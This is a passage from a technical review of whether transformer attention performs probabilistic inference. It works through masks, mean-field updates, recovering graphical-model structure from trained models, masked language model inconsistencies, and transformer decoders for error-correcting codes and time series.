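The time-series model of Xiong and colleagues has a mask of this kind. They divide several parallel series into patches of consecutive measurements. A patch can select only patches from the same series or the same time step. With two series and two time steps, let patches $a$ and $b$ belong to one series and $c$ and $d$ to the other, with $a$ and $c$ at the earlier time. Patches $a$ and $d$ cannot select each other, but $b$ can select either of them. The factor for $b$ is

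$$\exp(T_{Z_b,Z_a})+\exp(T_{Z_b,Z_d}),$$

which contains the labels of both. (Xiong and colleagues use one score matrix for links within a series and another for links across series, but a single matrix is enough here.)

With the two-label scores from before, suppose that $b$ and $c$ both have label A. The probability that $d$ has label A is 0.853 if $a$ also has it, but 0.904 if $a$ has label B, because when $a$ fits badly with $b$ and $c$, those two patches are more likely to be linked to $d$. The labels of $a$ and $d$ are therefore dependent even when we know all the other labels. In a larger grid, any blocked pair shares a factor in the same way, so this mask creates no independencies between labels after we sum out the selections.

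Stacking layers also lets information travel along indirect paths. Suppose word 3 cannot attend to word 1 but gives weight 0.5 each to word 2 and itself, and word 2 gives weight 0.5 each to word 1 and itself. If heads copy vectors unchanged and there are no residual connections, word 3's vector contains nothing from word 1 after one layer, but a quarter of it comes from word 1 after two. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) treats a mask as a directed graph and adds up the contributions along all such paths. It shows that under a causal mask, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, because the first token can reach every later one both directly and through intermediate tokens.

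Some models learn the mask. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a method for finding which time series influence which, adds the logarithm of a learned gate to each attention score and uses the same gates in every layer. Attention is the only route between series, because normalisation and the feed-forward blocks act on each token separately. A gate of exactly zero would block a direct link, but with several layers, influence could still pass through a third series.

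A small positive gate does not block the link. A gate of 0.01 multiplies the exponentiated score by 0.01. If three sources have equal scores and only one has this gate, that source gets a weight of 0.005. But if its score is 5 points higher than the others', its weight is 0.43.

### One-way messages

A causal mask removes one direction of every link. In the two-variable model, $s_1$ no longer receives a message from $s_2$, and the updates become

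$$m_1=\tanh\theta_1,\qquad m_2=\tanh(\theta_2+Jm_1).$$

These updates do not minimise the mean-field free energy. With a field of 0.5 on $s_1$, no field on $s_2$ and a coupling of 0.5, they give $m_1=0.462$ and $m_2=0.227$. At that point, the derivative of the free energy with respect to $m_1$ is $-Jm_2=-0.11$, so increasing $m_1$ would lower the free energy.

We also can't find another function of $m_1$ and $m_2$ whose gradient supplies both messages. The messages violate the same symmetry condition as feed-forward blocks with unrelated matrices, because $m_2$ has no effect on the message to $s_1$, while $m_1$ has an effect of 0.5 on the message to $s_2$. The one-way updates instead minimise a separate objective for each variable, with the earlier means held fixed.

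One-way updates are not necessarily less accurate, as the pairs $(m_1,m_2)$ in the next table show.

| Evidence | Exact | Two-way mean field | One-way updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of 0.5 on $s_1$ | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.563, 0.274 | 0.462, 0.227 |
| Field of 0.5 on $s_2$ | 0.214, 0.462 | 0.274, 0.563 | 0, 0.462 |

If the evidence comes first, the mask prevents the echo that makes the two-way answer wrong. If the evidence comes second, $s_1$ never receives it and keeps a mean of zero. That mean is still correct given only the first token, so a decoder can give good beliefs about each position given the text up to that point. But together these beliefs are not the marginals of a single posterior given the whole text.

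Researchers who study attention as a dynamical system have found the same obstacle. *YuriiFormer* (2026) describes an attention layer as a gradient step on a pairwise interaction energy between tokens, modulated by two learned transformations. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) relies on symmetric interactions for such a description, and gives masked attention as an important example of a non-symmetric interaction.

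The layers can still converge without an energy function. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) studied an idealised decoder with continuous depth, the same weights throughout and no feed-forward blocks in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*. The first token moves independently of the others, so they could analyse the tokens in order without needing an energy function. They proved that when the value matrix is the identity, all tokens eventually converge to the position of the first for almost every starting point, whatever the query and key matrices are. In one simulation, 200 tokens first formed seven clusters that barely moved for a long time. The limit cannot represent separate posterior beliefs, because every position ends up with the same vector.

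*Tree Attention* (2024) does write causal attention as the gradient of a single function, but with respect to different variables. It adds an auxiliary vector $\zeta_i$ for each position, which for one head amounts to

$$F(\zeta)=\sum_i\ln\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j+\zeta_i\cdot v_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\zeta_i$ and then setting $\zeta_i$ to zero gives the attention output at position $i$. The formula is correct, but it does not show that the layers descend on $F$, because they update the token vectors rather than $\zeta$.

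### What a near-zero weight implies

A near-zero $\alpha_{ij}$ means that this head, in this layer and for this input, passes little from $j$ to $i$, unless the value vector at $j$ is unusually long. On Singh and Buckley's reading, the link also has a low posterior probability under the head's model. Other heads can still use the link, and later layers can bring the same information to $i$ through other tokens.

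A near-zero weight is specific to the current context, so it also does not show that replacing token $j$ would leave the output unchanged. If there are two keys, with scores of 5 and 0, the second gets a weight of 0.007. Replacing the second token with one whose key also scores 5 would raise its weight to 0.5.

In Wu and Tu's model, the labels of words $i$ and $j$ can be dependent even when word $i$ has a near-zero probability of selecting word $j$. Word $j$ may select word $i$, another channel may link them, or both may be linked to a third word. Even if every direct link between them is unlikely, their labels can remain dependent through the unknown selections of other words, as the labels of patches $a$ and $d$ do.

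*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that attention weights, even when multiplied through the layers, show how a model routes information internally but not how much a token influences the final prediction.

The output at $i$ is guaranteed not to depend on token $j$ only if every path from $j$ to $i$ through the network contains an exact zero. This guarantee is about the network's computation, not the text. For example, a causal mask makes the vector for "New" independent of whether the next word is "York", although the two words are strongly dependent in English.

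## Can dependencies in the data be read off a trained transformer?

For data from a Potts model, the weights of a suitable attention layer show which variables depend on each other directly. The Potts model extends the earlier examples of coupled two-valued variables to variables with more values. In an ordinary transformer, however, a near-zero attention weight does not show that two tokens are independent.

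### Recovering the couplings of a Potts model

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, sampled sequences of $L$ symbols from the distribution

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,U_{s_is_j}\Big).$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly positions $i$ and $j$ interact, $U_{ab}$ measures how well symbols $a$ and $b$ go together, and $\beta$ scales all the log-potentials. They then trained networks to predict one masked symbol from all the others. The correct prediction is

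$$P(s_i=a\mid\text{rest})=\mathrm{softmax}_a\Big(\beta\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,U_{a s_j}\Big).$$

Because only one variable is hidden, the network just has to add up the log-potentials on the links of position $i$ and does not need to marginalise.

A variant called factored attention can do this in one layer. Its attention weights $A_{ij}$ are a softmax over learned scores for pairs of positions and ignore the symbols, while its values depend only on the symbols. The output is

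$$\mathrm{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_jA_{ij}\,V_{a s_j}\Big),$$

which matches the Potts formula if $A_{ij}V=\beta J_{ij}U$. The attention weights are then couplings. In Singh and Buckley's model, by contrast, they are posterior probabilities of links.

Suppose position 1 interacts with positions 2 and 3, with $\beta J=1$ on both links, and positions 2 and 3 do not interact. If $V=2U$, position 1 needs a weight of 0.5 on each neighbour. Position 2 needs 0.5 on position 1 and zero on position 3. It can put the remaining 0.5 on itself, because a masked position has a value of zero and adds nothing to the output. The weights can thus represent positions with different numbers of links, although a softmax can only approach zero. Representing a mixture of positive and negative couplings would take a second head with reversed values. The couplings in the experiments were all 0 or 1.

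Here a zero weight does imply independence. The layer's output is the complete conditional distribution of one symbol given all the others, so if $A_{23}=0$, the symbols at positions 2 and 3 are independent given the symbol at position 1. They are still correlated when the symbol at position 1 is unknown.

The training loss is the average of $-\ln P(s_i\mid\text{rest})$ over positions. Statisticians already used this loss, under the name pseudo-likelihood, to estimate couplings from data. The estimates converge to the true parameters as the amount of data grows, if the model can represent the true distribution.

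Rende and colleagues tested this on 3,000 sequences of 20 positions, with 20 possible symbols at each position. Factored attention reached the lowest possible loss and recovered the couplings perfectly. A standard one-layer transformer did not reach that loss, and its attention weights only roughly resembled the couplings. A standard three-layer transformer predicted better, but its nonlinear layers do not reduce to a single attention map that can be compared with $J$.

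Standard attention struggles here because its weights depend on the symbols as well as the positions. Suppose two neighbours have equal couplings, but the symbol at one adds 1 to its attention score. The weights become 0.731 and 0.269, as if one coupling were almost three times as strong as the other. Rende and colleagues varied how much symbols and positions were mixed and found that separating them completely worked best. They also cite a 2020 study of protein sequences by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which one factored layer performed as well as a deep transformer and much better than one standard layer.

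The method relies on the interactions being pairwise and the same in every sequence. In language, interactions are not all pairwise, and which words depend on each other varies from sentence to sentence.

### Learning a causal graph by gradient descent

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, keep the graph fixed but draw a new table of transition probabilities $\pi$ for each sequence. Each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose symbol influences its own according to $\pi$. The last symbol is random, and the network has to predict what would follow it under $\pi$, which it must estimate from the sequence.

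The trained networks had two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. The first layer copies the parent's symbol to each position. The second attends to positions whose parent had the same symbol as the last token and averages the symbols there. When every parent is the preceding position, the two layers form an induction head, a circuit researchers had already found in language models. The part of the first layer's weight matrix that compares positions converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere.

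Nichani and colleagues prove this convergence for a simplified two-layer transformer and a tree-shaped graph. The gradient of the first layer contains the $\chi^2$-mutual information between tokens,

$$\sum_{x,y}\frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)p(y)}-1,$$

which is zero if the two tokens are independent. Every path from an earlier token to position $i$ runs through the parent of $i$, and information can only be lost along the way, so no earlier token is more informative than the parent. For a sequence of bits that flip with probability 0.1 at each step, the measure is 0.64 for the preceding bit and 0.41 for the one before it. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the correct link fastest.

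This argument compares tokens two at a time, which is enough for a tree but not for every graph. If a bit is the exclusive-or of two earlier random bits, neither of those bits alone carries any information about it. The proof does not extend to graphs with several parents per position, but for these Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that distributes the links over several heads, and they found that trained transformers learned this solution in their task.

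### Independence tests on a pretrained model

A method for ordinary text has to find a separate graph for each sentence. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, try to do this from the attention matrix of the last layer. They start from a linear causal model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise,

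$$X=GX+\Lambda U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X=(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U.$$

$G$ contains the weights of the causal links, $U$ is the noise and $\Lambda$ is its scale. The output of an attention head has a similar form, $Z=AV$. Rohekar and colleagues match $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and the values $V$ with the noise $U$. If the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance matrix of the outputs is $AA^\top$.

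Their procedure converts this matrix to correlations and then tests whether pairs of tokens remain correlated after adjusting for other tokens. A standard causal discovery algorithm infers graph structure from the results. Different causal graphs can imply the same independencies, so the algorithm usually cannot determine every arrow and returns a class of graphs.

For example, take three tokens with the attention matrix

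$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Pair of tokens | Correlation | After adjusting for the remaining token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.707 | 0.632 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.408 | 0 |

Token 3 gives equal weight to tokens 1 and 2, but the tests find a direct link only to token 2. This matches the linear model, where token 1 influences token 3 only through token 2. The procedure can thus distinguish direct from indirect dependence even when the raw weights are equal.

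However, the result depends on the assumption that different tokens' values are uncorrelated. If the values of tokens 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5, their outputs have a correlation of 0.378 after adjusting for token 2, but the procedure still gives zero because it uses only $A$. Rohekar and colleagues justify the assumption with the central limit theorem, which describes the shape of a sum's distribution and does not imply that different sums are uncorrelated. Even if the columns of the value matrix were independent random vectors, the covariance between two tokens' values would be proportional to the dot product of their input vectors. Earlier layers have already mixed information between the last layer's input vectors, so there is little reason to expect those dot products to be zero.

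Rohekar and colleagues also present a theorem that the true graph belongs to the class their method returns. The theorem assumes that a linear causal model of this kind generated each sequence, that all independencies follow from the graph, and that each token has a unique output vector. These assumptions do not seem to be enough. If earlier layers do all the mixing and every token in the last layer attends only to itself, the tokens can still have unique output vectors, but $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the tests find no dependence.

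In their experiments, Rohekar and colleagues used the recovered graphs to look for small sets of words that explain a prediction, meaning that masking them changes the prediction. They did not compare the graphs with known ones. The next table gives the average number of words needed for a BERT model that classifies film reviews.

| Method | 20-token reviews | 60-token reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Search by attention weight | 5.52 | 13.14 |
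| Same search, keeping only words that weaken the prediction | 3.62 | 6.41 |
| Search using the recovered graph | 2.82 | 3.53 |

For one negative review, the graph-based search chose "bad" and "but", while the other methods chose "bad" with either "pizza" or "cinema". On film recommendations, it found a smaller set than the search by attention weight in about 25% of cases and a larger one in 10%. The graphs therefore help identify what influences the model's predictions, but they could rank words usefully even if their conditional independencies were wrong.

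### Masked predictions without a joint distribution

We can also ignore the attention weights and use a masked language model's predictions. The model gives the probability of each word given all the others, and for a Potts model, such conditionals determine the whole graph. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, claimed that BERT itself defines a Markov random field over sentences. They treat the score for each word in its context as a log-potential and add up the scores:

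$$p(x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_t f_t(x_t\mid x_{\setminus t})\Big),$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with word $t$ masked.

This defines a joint distribution, but its conditionals generally aren't BERT's predictions. Wang and Cho derive the probability of $x_t$ from the term $f_t$ alone, although $x_t$ also appears as context in every other term. In the two-variable model with a coupling of 0.5 and no fields, the variables agree with probability 0.731. Using the logarithms of the model's conditional probabilities as scores counts the coupling twice and raises this probability to 0.881. Cho followed the paper with a 2019 post titled "BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF", which *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) cites.

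Text sampled from BERT by repeatedly masking and replacing one word was fairly fluent. Human raters gave text from the smaller BERT model an average of 2.65 out of 4, compared with 2.80 for text from GPT.

Correcting the formula would not be enough if BERT's predictions contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates such a contradiction with two words, each "yes" or "no". In one order, the estimates give the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the second is, so both are "yes" with probability 0.81. In the other order, they give the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" if the first is, so both are "yes" with probability 0.01.

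*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why a masked language model's predictions may not fit any single joint distribution. For sentences of $L$ words from a vocabulary of size $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free numbers, whereas predictions of one masked word have $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$. With two words and a vocabulary of two, the joint distribution has three free numbers and the predictions have four, so the predictions must satisfy one constraint to fit a joint distribution. A decoder doesn't have this problem because multiplying its next-word probabilities always gives a joint distribution.

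The constraint is a symmetry condition. If changing "white" to "brown" triples the odds of "cats" over "dogs" as the next word, then changing "dogs" to "cats" must triple the odds of "brown" over "white". A perfectly trained masked model would satisfy this, since its predictions would be the true conditional probabilities of the language.

Young and colleagues measured the violations in RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 7,431 sets of four word pairs like these. They computed one of the eight conditional probabilities from the other seven and compared it with the model's own value. The logarithms differed by 0.84 on average for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger, so one probability was typically more than twice the other. They acknowledge that these numbers depend on how they chose the word pairs.

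Young and colleagues also tested UL2-20B, a model that predicts masked spans of text. They masked different parts of a question and supplied the masked words separately, so the model always had the same information. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's answers to two such versions differed 14% of the time. For each question, they then chose the answer with the highest probability in any version, which often improved accuracy considerably.

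In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) compared several ways to construct a joint distribution close to BERT's predictions. They used only two masked words so that they could compute everything exactly. The simplest construction multiplies BERT's predictions with both words masked, as if the words were independent. One Markov random field uses BERT's raw scores, and another uses its log-probabilities. The Hammersley–Clifford–Besag formula combines ratios of conditionals and would recover the exact joint distribution if BERT's conditionals were consistent. The Arnold–Gokhale method searches for the joint distribution whose conditionals are closest to BERT's. The table gives the perplexity of adjacent word pairs for the smaller BERT model on SNLI, a collection of short sentences, and XSUM, a collection of summaries.

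| Joint distribution | SNLI | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| Markov random field, raw scores | 13,568 | 2,210 |
| Markov random field, log-probabilities | 126.1 | 47.6 |
| Hammersley–Clifford–Besag | 589.0 | 174.3 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 21.6 | 8.4 |

If the conditionals were consistent, the last two rows would be identical. The differences were much smaller for words chosen at random positions, which usually depend on each other less. The Arnold–Gokhale distribution predicted single words slightly better than BERT itself on SNLI (perplexity 13.3 versus 13.8), but slightly worse on XSUM.

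Inconsistent conditionals make it harder to recover a graph. To test whether two words are independent given the rest of the sentence, we could change one and check whether the prediction for the other stays the same. In a true joint distribution, the result doesn't depend on which word we change. A masked model might show a dependence in one direction but not the other, in which case no single undirected graph describes its predictions.

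### Clustering the final vectors

Fu tried to recover a graph from the token vectors of four models, using film reviews and posts from X. Fu took each token's vector from the last layer, removed punctuation, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which is high if they point in similar directions. Single-linkage clustering then merged the most similar tokens first and joined the groups into a hierarchy. Two of the models were general-purpose text encoders or sentiment classifiers based on BERT, and the other two were embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search.

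Most compounds and phrases, such as "cleaned up", formed groups early, and some pronouns were close to the words they referred to. In models with a special token for classifying the whole text, this token joined the hierarchy last. Fu concludes that the models represent it as the root cause of the text, consistent with the hierarchical graph Fu used to derive attention.

Clustering does not test this graph, because single linkage returns a hierarchy for any set of similarities. It also cannot distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In the example with three tokens, the correlation was 0.707 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.577 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.408 between tokens 1 and 3, and tokens 1 and 3 were independent given token 2. If we raise the correlation between tokens 1 and 3 to 0.5, they become dependent given token 2, with an adjusted correlation of 0.159. But clustering gives the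 same hierarchy in both cases, merging tokens 1 and 2 at 0.707 and adding token 3 at 0.577.

A simpler explanation is that the classification token joins late because its vector has a different purpose from the word vectors and so may be unlike all of them. Single linkage adds such outliers last. Fu leaves comparing attention maps with known dependency graphs to future work. That comparison would test whether the trained model reveals dependencies in the data, but the clustering results are evidence only that the final vectors group related words.

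### Independent factors in separate subspaces

The residual stream might also reveal independence at a coarser level, between whole groups of hidden variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied this with five hidden processes running side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, the three-state process from their earlier work on belief states. Each process produced a symbol at every step, and a single token encoded all five symbols. The 432 possible tokens were arbitrary numbers, so nothing in an individual token showed that it had parts.

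Each process has a three-dimensional belief state, which varies in two dimensions because it is normalised. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only $5\times2=10$. The separate beliefs lose nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, each process's belief can be updated on its own. With $\otimes$ for the product that combines separate transition tables into a joint one, the condition is

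$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_5^{(x)}.$$

Beliefs that start out independent then stay independent, as in the belief-patching experiment with two agents.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream. By this measure, representing the five beliefs separately would take 10 dimensions, and representing the joint belief would take 135. Linear maps recovered all five belief states accurately. To check whether the network represented them in separate directions, Shai and colleagues changed the symbols of one process at a time and measured which directions in the stream responded. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the sets together spanned 12, so they were nearly orthogonal. The main network's vectors had only 120 entries, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 entries gave similar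 results.

In another experiment, each process in a chain depended on the outputs of those before it, and the network still represented the processes in separate subspaces. Separate subspaces therefore don't imply that the processes are unconditionally independent, only that they may be independent given the tokens.

Even that inference is unreliable. Shai and colleagues broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. In a simple example, two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token normally shows both but is random 20% of the time. If the token shows (1, 1), the bits are (1, 1) with probability 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each bit is then 1 with probability 0.9. But if we learn that the first bit is 0, the token must have been random, and the probability that the second bit is 1 falls to 0.5, a dependence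 that separate beliefs about each bit cannot represent.

With 20% random tokens, the trained network nonetheless used about as many dimensions as separate beliefs require. At higher noise levels, the networks also started with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, when their predictions improved. A researcher who inferred independence from the separate subspaces would have been wrong about the noisy data, and early in training would have been wrong at every noise level. Like mean-field inference, the networks used a product of separate beliefs where the true posterior was not a product, but the experiments do not show that they minimised a free energy.

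Recurrent networks, which have no attention, also tended towards separate beliefs, so this tendency is not specific to transformer layers. Finding the subspaces also required knowing the hidden processes, to fit the linear maps and to vary one process at a time. Shai and colleagues note that applying the idea to language models will require new methods for finding such subspaces without knowing the factors in advance.

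## Does building a factor graph into a transformer help?

Designers can build a factor graph into a transformer instead of looking for one in a trained model. If a layer works like inference, a correct graph should improve its predictions, and changing a potential should change them in a foreseeable way. An improvement would show that the graph is a useful inductive bias, a built-in assumption that helps a network learn from limited data, but not that ordinary transformers, which lack the graph, run the same algorithm. Even the modified network may not be running inference, since a graph can also help by hiding irrelevant inputs or reducing overfitting.

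### Decoding with a known factor graph

Error-correcting codes are a good test because their designers choose the factor graph. A sender turns $k$ message bits into a codeword of $n$ bits, in which certain groups of bits must each contain an even number of ones. Each of these rules is a parity check. The parity-check matrix $H$ has one row per check, with a 1 for every bit that the check covers. The receiver gets a noisy number $y_i$ for each bit. If $s_i$ is $+1$ when bit $i$ is 0 and $-1$ when it is 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is

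$$p(x\mid y)\propto\prod_i\exp\big(y_is_i/\sigma^2\big)\prod_c\mathbf 1[\text{check } c \text{ holds}].$$

The last factor is 1 if the check holds and 0 if it fails.

Belief propagation is a standard decoder for such graphs. Suppose a check covers three bits, and two of them have log-odds of 2 and 1 of being 0. The third must be 0 if those two are equal, which happens with probability $0.881\times0.731+0.119\times0.269=0.676$. The check therefore sends the third bit a message with log-odds of 0.74, which is lower than either input.

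Mean-field inference fails on this factor. The log-potential of a forbidden state is minus infinity, so the free energy is infinite if the belief about even one of the three bits is uncertain. A decoder that keeps uncertain beliefs about single bits therefore can't be doing mean-field inference on the code's own graph.

Choukroun and Wolf, in *Error Correction Code Transformer* (2022), built the graph into an encoder with one token per bit and one per check. A bit's token starts as a learned vector multiplied by $|y_i|$, which measures the reliability of the received value. The sign of a check's token shows whether the check holds when each received value is rounded to the nearer bit. The network predicts from these inputs which bits the noise flipped. The inputs don't depend on which codeword the sender chose, so training on the all-zero codeword is enough. The training loss is cross-entropy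 for each bit, so exact marginals again minimize it.

A mask limits attention to tokens that the graph connects. A bit can attend to itself, its checks and its Markov blanket, which is the set of other bits that share a check with it. A check can attend to itself and its bits. For example, one version of the seven-bit Hamming code has three checks, which cover bits 1, 2, 4 and 5; bits 1, 3, 4 and 6; and bits 2, 3, 4 and 7. Bit 5 is only in the first check, so it can attend only to that check and bits 1, 2, 4 and 5. The mask allows 64 of the 100 entries in the attention matrix.

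Choukroun and Wolf expect an unreliable bit to have little influence on the first layer's attention scores, because its vector is short. But their network uses pre-norm layers, and layer norm removes a vector's length. In the network as they describe it, the first attention block can therefore use which checks fail but not how reliable each bit is. The residual stream preserves the reliabilities, and later layers can recover them from how much the first block's output has changed each vector's direction.

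The mask reduced the loss by 66% to 76% on three codes compared with an unmasked network. This does not show how much of the gain comes from having the right graph and how much from having fewer connections. Comparing it with a mask of the same density taken from another code would separate these effects.

### Error rates against belief propagation

*CrossMPT* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) moved the design closer to belief propagation. Each layer first updates the bits from the checks, using $H^\top$ as the mask, and then updates the checks from the updated bits, using $H$. Bits no longer attend to other bits directly. In the Hamming example, only the 12 links between bits and checks remain, each used in both directions.

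The table shows bit errors per million at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, converted from the published results. The numbers after each code's name are $n$ and $k$. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes have sparse checks and suit belief propagation, while BCH and polar codes tend to have denser checks and many short loops. The learned version of belief propagation adds trained networks to the standard algorithm.

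| Decoder | LDPC (49, 24) | BCH (63, 45) | Polar (64, 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation, 5 rounds | 689 | 7,010 | 17,600 |
| Belief propagation, 50 rounds | 277 | 3,890 | 4,610 |
| Learned belief propagation, 50 rounds | 84 | 1,010 | 593 |
| Choukroun and Wolf, 6 layers | 165 | 414 | 79 |
| Park and colleagues, 6 layers | 73 | 275 | 47 |

On the LDPC code, the masked transformer with six layers makes fewer errors than ordinary belief propagation but more than learned belief propagation. With ten layers, it makes 73 errors per million. At 4 dB, where the noise is stronger, the six-layer network makes 2,180 errors per million, slightly more than the 1,970 for 50 rounds of belief propagation.

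On the polar code, the transformers make far fewer errors than belief propagation. Running belief propagation on the same graph would give the same error rates, so this is evidence that they have learned something else, which handles loops better. Park and colleagues also report results close to those of an optimal decoder on two 31-bit BCH codes. On the (64, 32) polar code, a specialised decoder makes about 23 errors per million, fewer than either transformer.

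Some comparisons in *CrossMPT* are less fair than they appear. For several codes, including an LDPC code with 121 bits, the main table lists belief-propagation results as taken after 50 rounds, but Choukroun and Wolf's paper reports the same numbers after five. In a separate test on two LDPC codes, *CrossMPT* also outperformed belief propagation with up to 100 rounds, so that advantage does not depend on the mislabelled rows.

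The improvement over the older transformer is also hard to attribute to the sparser graph. When Park and colleagues removed the links within bits and within checks from the older design, its performance hardly changed. The alternating updates may matter more, because they let information travel from bits to checks and back within one layer. These updates still differ from belief propagation, because a message to a node doesn't leave out the information that node sent.

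When Park and colleagues corrupted one bit of a short LDPC code, attention to that bit rose in the network's first layers and fell once the network had corrected it. In belief propagation, too, the least reliable bits largely determine a check's messages. But most good decoders would have to identify those bits, so this pattern doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

### One code, several graphs

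The same set of codewords can give different masks, depending on which checks we use to define it. If two checks hold, their sum also holds, and any bits that appear in both cancel. In the Hamming example, we can replace the second check with the sum of the first two, which covers bits 2, 3, 5 and 6. The codewords and the exact posterior stay the same, but bits 5 and 6 now share a check and can attend to each other.

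*How to Mask in Error Correction Code Transformer* (2023) uses this freedom to make the mask sparser through the form of $H$, and to run two attention blocks in parallel with different masks for the same code. The best graph for a transformer therefore depends partly on the computation, as it does for belief propagation, whose errors also depend on the choice of $H$.

Choukroun and Wolf (2024), in *A Foundation Model for Error Correction Codes*, trained one decoder on several codes and applied it to a code it had not seen. According to *Unified Error Correction Code Transformer with Low Complexity* (2024), this decoder multiplies each attention weight by a learned function of the distance between the two tokens in the graph. Transfer to a new code doesn't show which algorithm the network runs, but it is better evidence that the network uses the graph than good performance on a single code,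 whose structure the network could learn in its weights.

Research on masked decoders continues. *Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* (2025) addresses the error floor, the point at which a cleaner signal stops reducing errors quickly. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) extends theoretical bounds on the generalisation error of transformer decoders to those that use a parity-check mask in attention.

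### A programmable graph for time series

For most data nobody knows the factor graph, but people may know something about it, for example that sales repeat every week. Xiong and colleagues designed ST-PT, their time-series version of Wu and Tu's model, to use such knowledge. Each patch of measurements has the same hidden variables as a word in the version of Wu and Tu's model with global features. A small neural network computes the unary potential from the measurements. A single softmax covers links within a series and links across series, so giving one link more probability leaves less for the others.

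The paper's questions are whether known patterns can be built into the model by changing the graph, whether an external condition can generate the potentials, and whether mean-field steps can produce a forecast one patch at a time.

Before any such changes, the model forecasts moderately well. On all seven standard datasets, its mean squared error, averaged over four forecast lengths, is lower than those of TimesNet and Crossformer but higher than those of TSMixer, TimeMixer and PatchTST. Its error is 6% to 16% higher than that of the best baseline on each dataset, though Xiong and colleagues describe it as within a few percent of strong baselines.

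Their claim that a round of updates is exactly a residual transformer block is wrong for the same reasons it is wrong for Wu and Tu's model, such as the shared keys and values. The update also omits the incoming messages, so changing the graph may not have the effect that mean-field theory predicts.

### Did the changes to the graph work?

Xiong and colleagues tested four changes on artificial data. The first adds a factor linking one series to a later value of another series that follows it with a known delay. The second adds a chain of hidden trend variables to each series. The third adjusts the links within a series according to its known period. The fourth forbids links between series that belong to different groups. The table gives the mean squared error before and after each change, for three dataset sizes.

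| Change | 150 samples | 1,500 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known delay | 0.261 → 0.219 | 0.021 → 0.019 | 0.0026 → 0.0023 |
| Trend variables | 0.611 → 0.497 | 0.113 → 0.080 | 0.064 → 0.061 |
| Known period | 0.230 → 0.222 | 0.216 → 0.213 | 0.194 → 0.195 |
| Correct groups | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.021 → 0.021 | 0.0026 → 0.0026 |

Xiong and colleagues expected prior knowledge to help most when data are scarce. The absolute gains did shrink as the datasets grew, but the relative gains were less regular. The trend variables reduced the error by 19%, 29% and 5%, and the known delay reduced it by 16%, 10% and 12%. The trend variables also helped more as noise increased, as one would expect from an assumption of smoothness.

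Restricting attention to the correct groups did not change the error. This mask does imply independence, because it splits the graph into three parts with no path between them. Xiong and colleagues infer from the equal errors that the unrestricted model had already learned to attend within the right groups. Examining the attention weights would test this more directly.

The formulas do not always carry out the intended change. To use the known period, the model multiplies each score by five times a cosine, which is 1 for patches a whole period apart and −1 for patches half a period apart. The paper describes this as adding the logarithm of the cosine to the log-potential, but that is a different operation, and the logarithm is undefined when the cosine is negative. Multiplication raises the scores of patches in the same phase only if those scores are positive. A score of −2 becomes −10 for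 a patch in the same phase and +10 for one in the opposite phase, so the model gives more weight to the wrong patch. Training can adapt the scores, but this may be one reason the known period helped so little.

The factor added for the delay should send messages in both directions, because the later series also carries evidence about the earlier one. The published update sends them only to the later series. The trend variables exchange messages both ways along their chain, but their update normalises the sum of the messages directly instead of applying the softmax that mean-field inference requires. These edits add useful connections, but their success is weak evidence for the mean-field account.

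On real data the gains were small. With 5% of the usual training data, the trend variables reduced the error on hourly temperatures of electrical transformers (the ETTh1 dataset) from 0.619 to 0.601 and slightly reduced it on two other datasets, but increased it on both datasets with measurements every 15 minutes. With all the training data, they raised the error on ETTh2 from 0.286 to 0.305.

### Generated potentials and step-by-step forecasts

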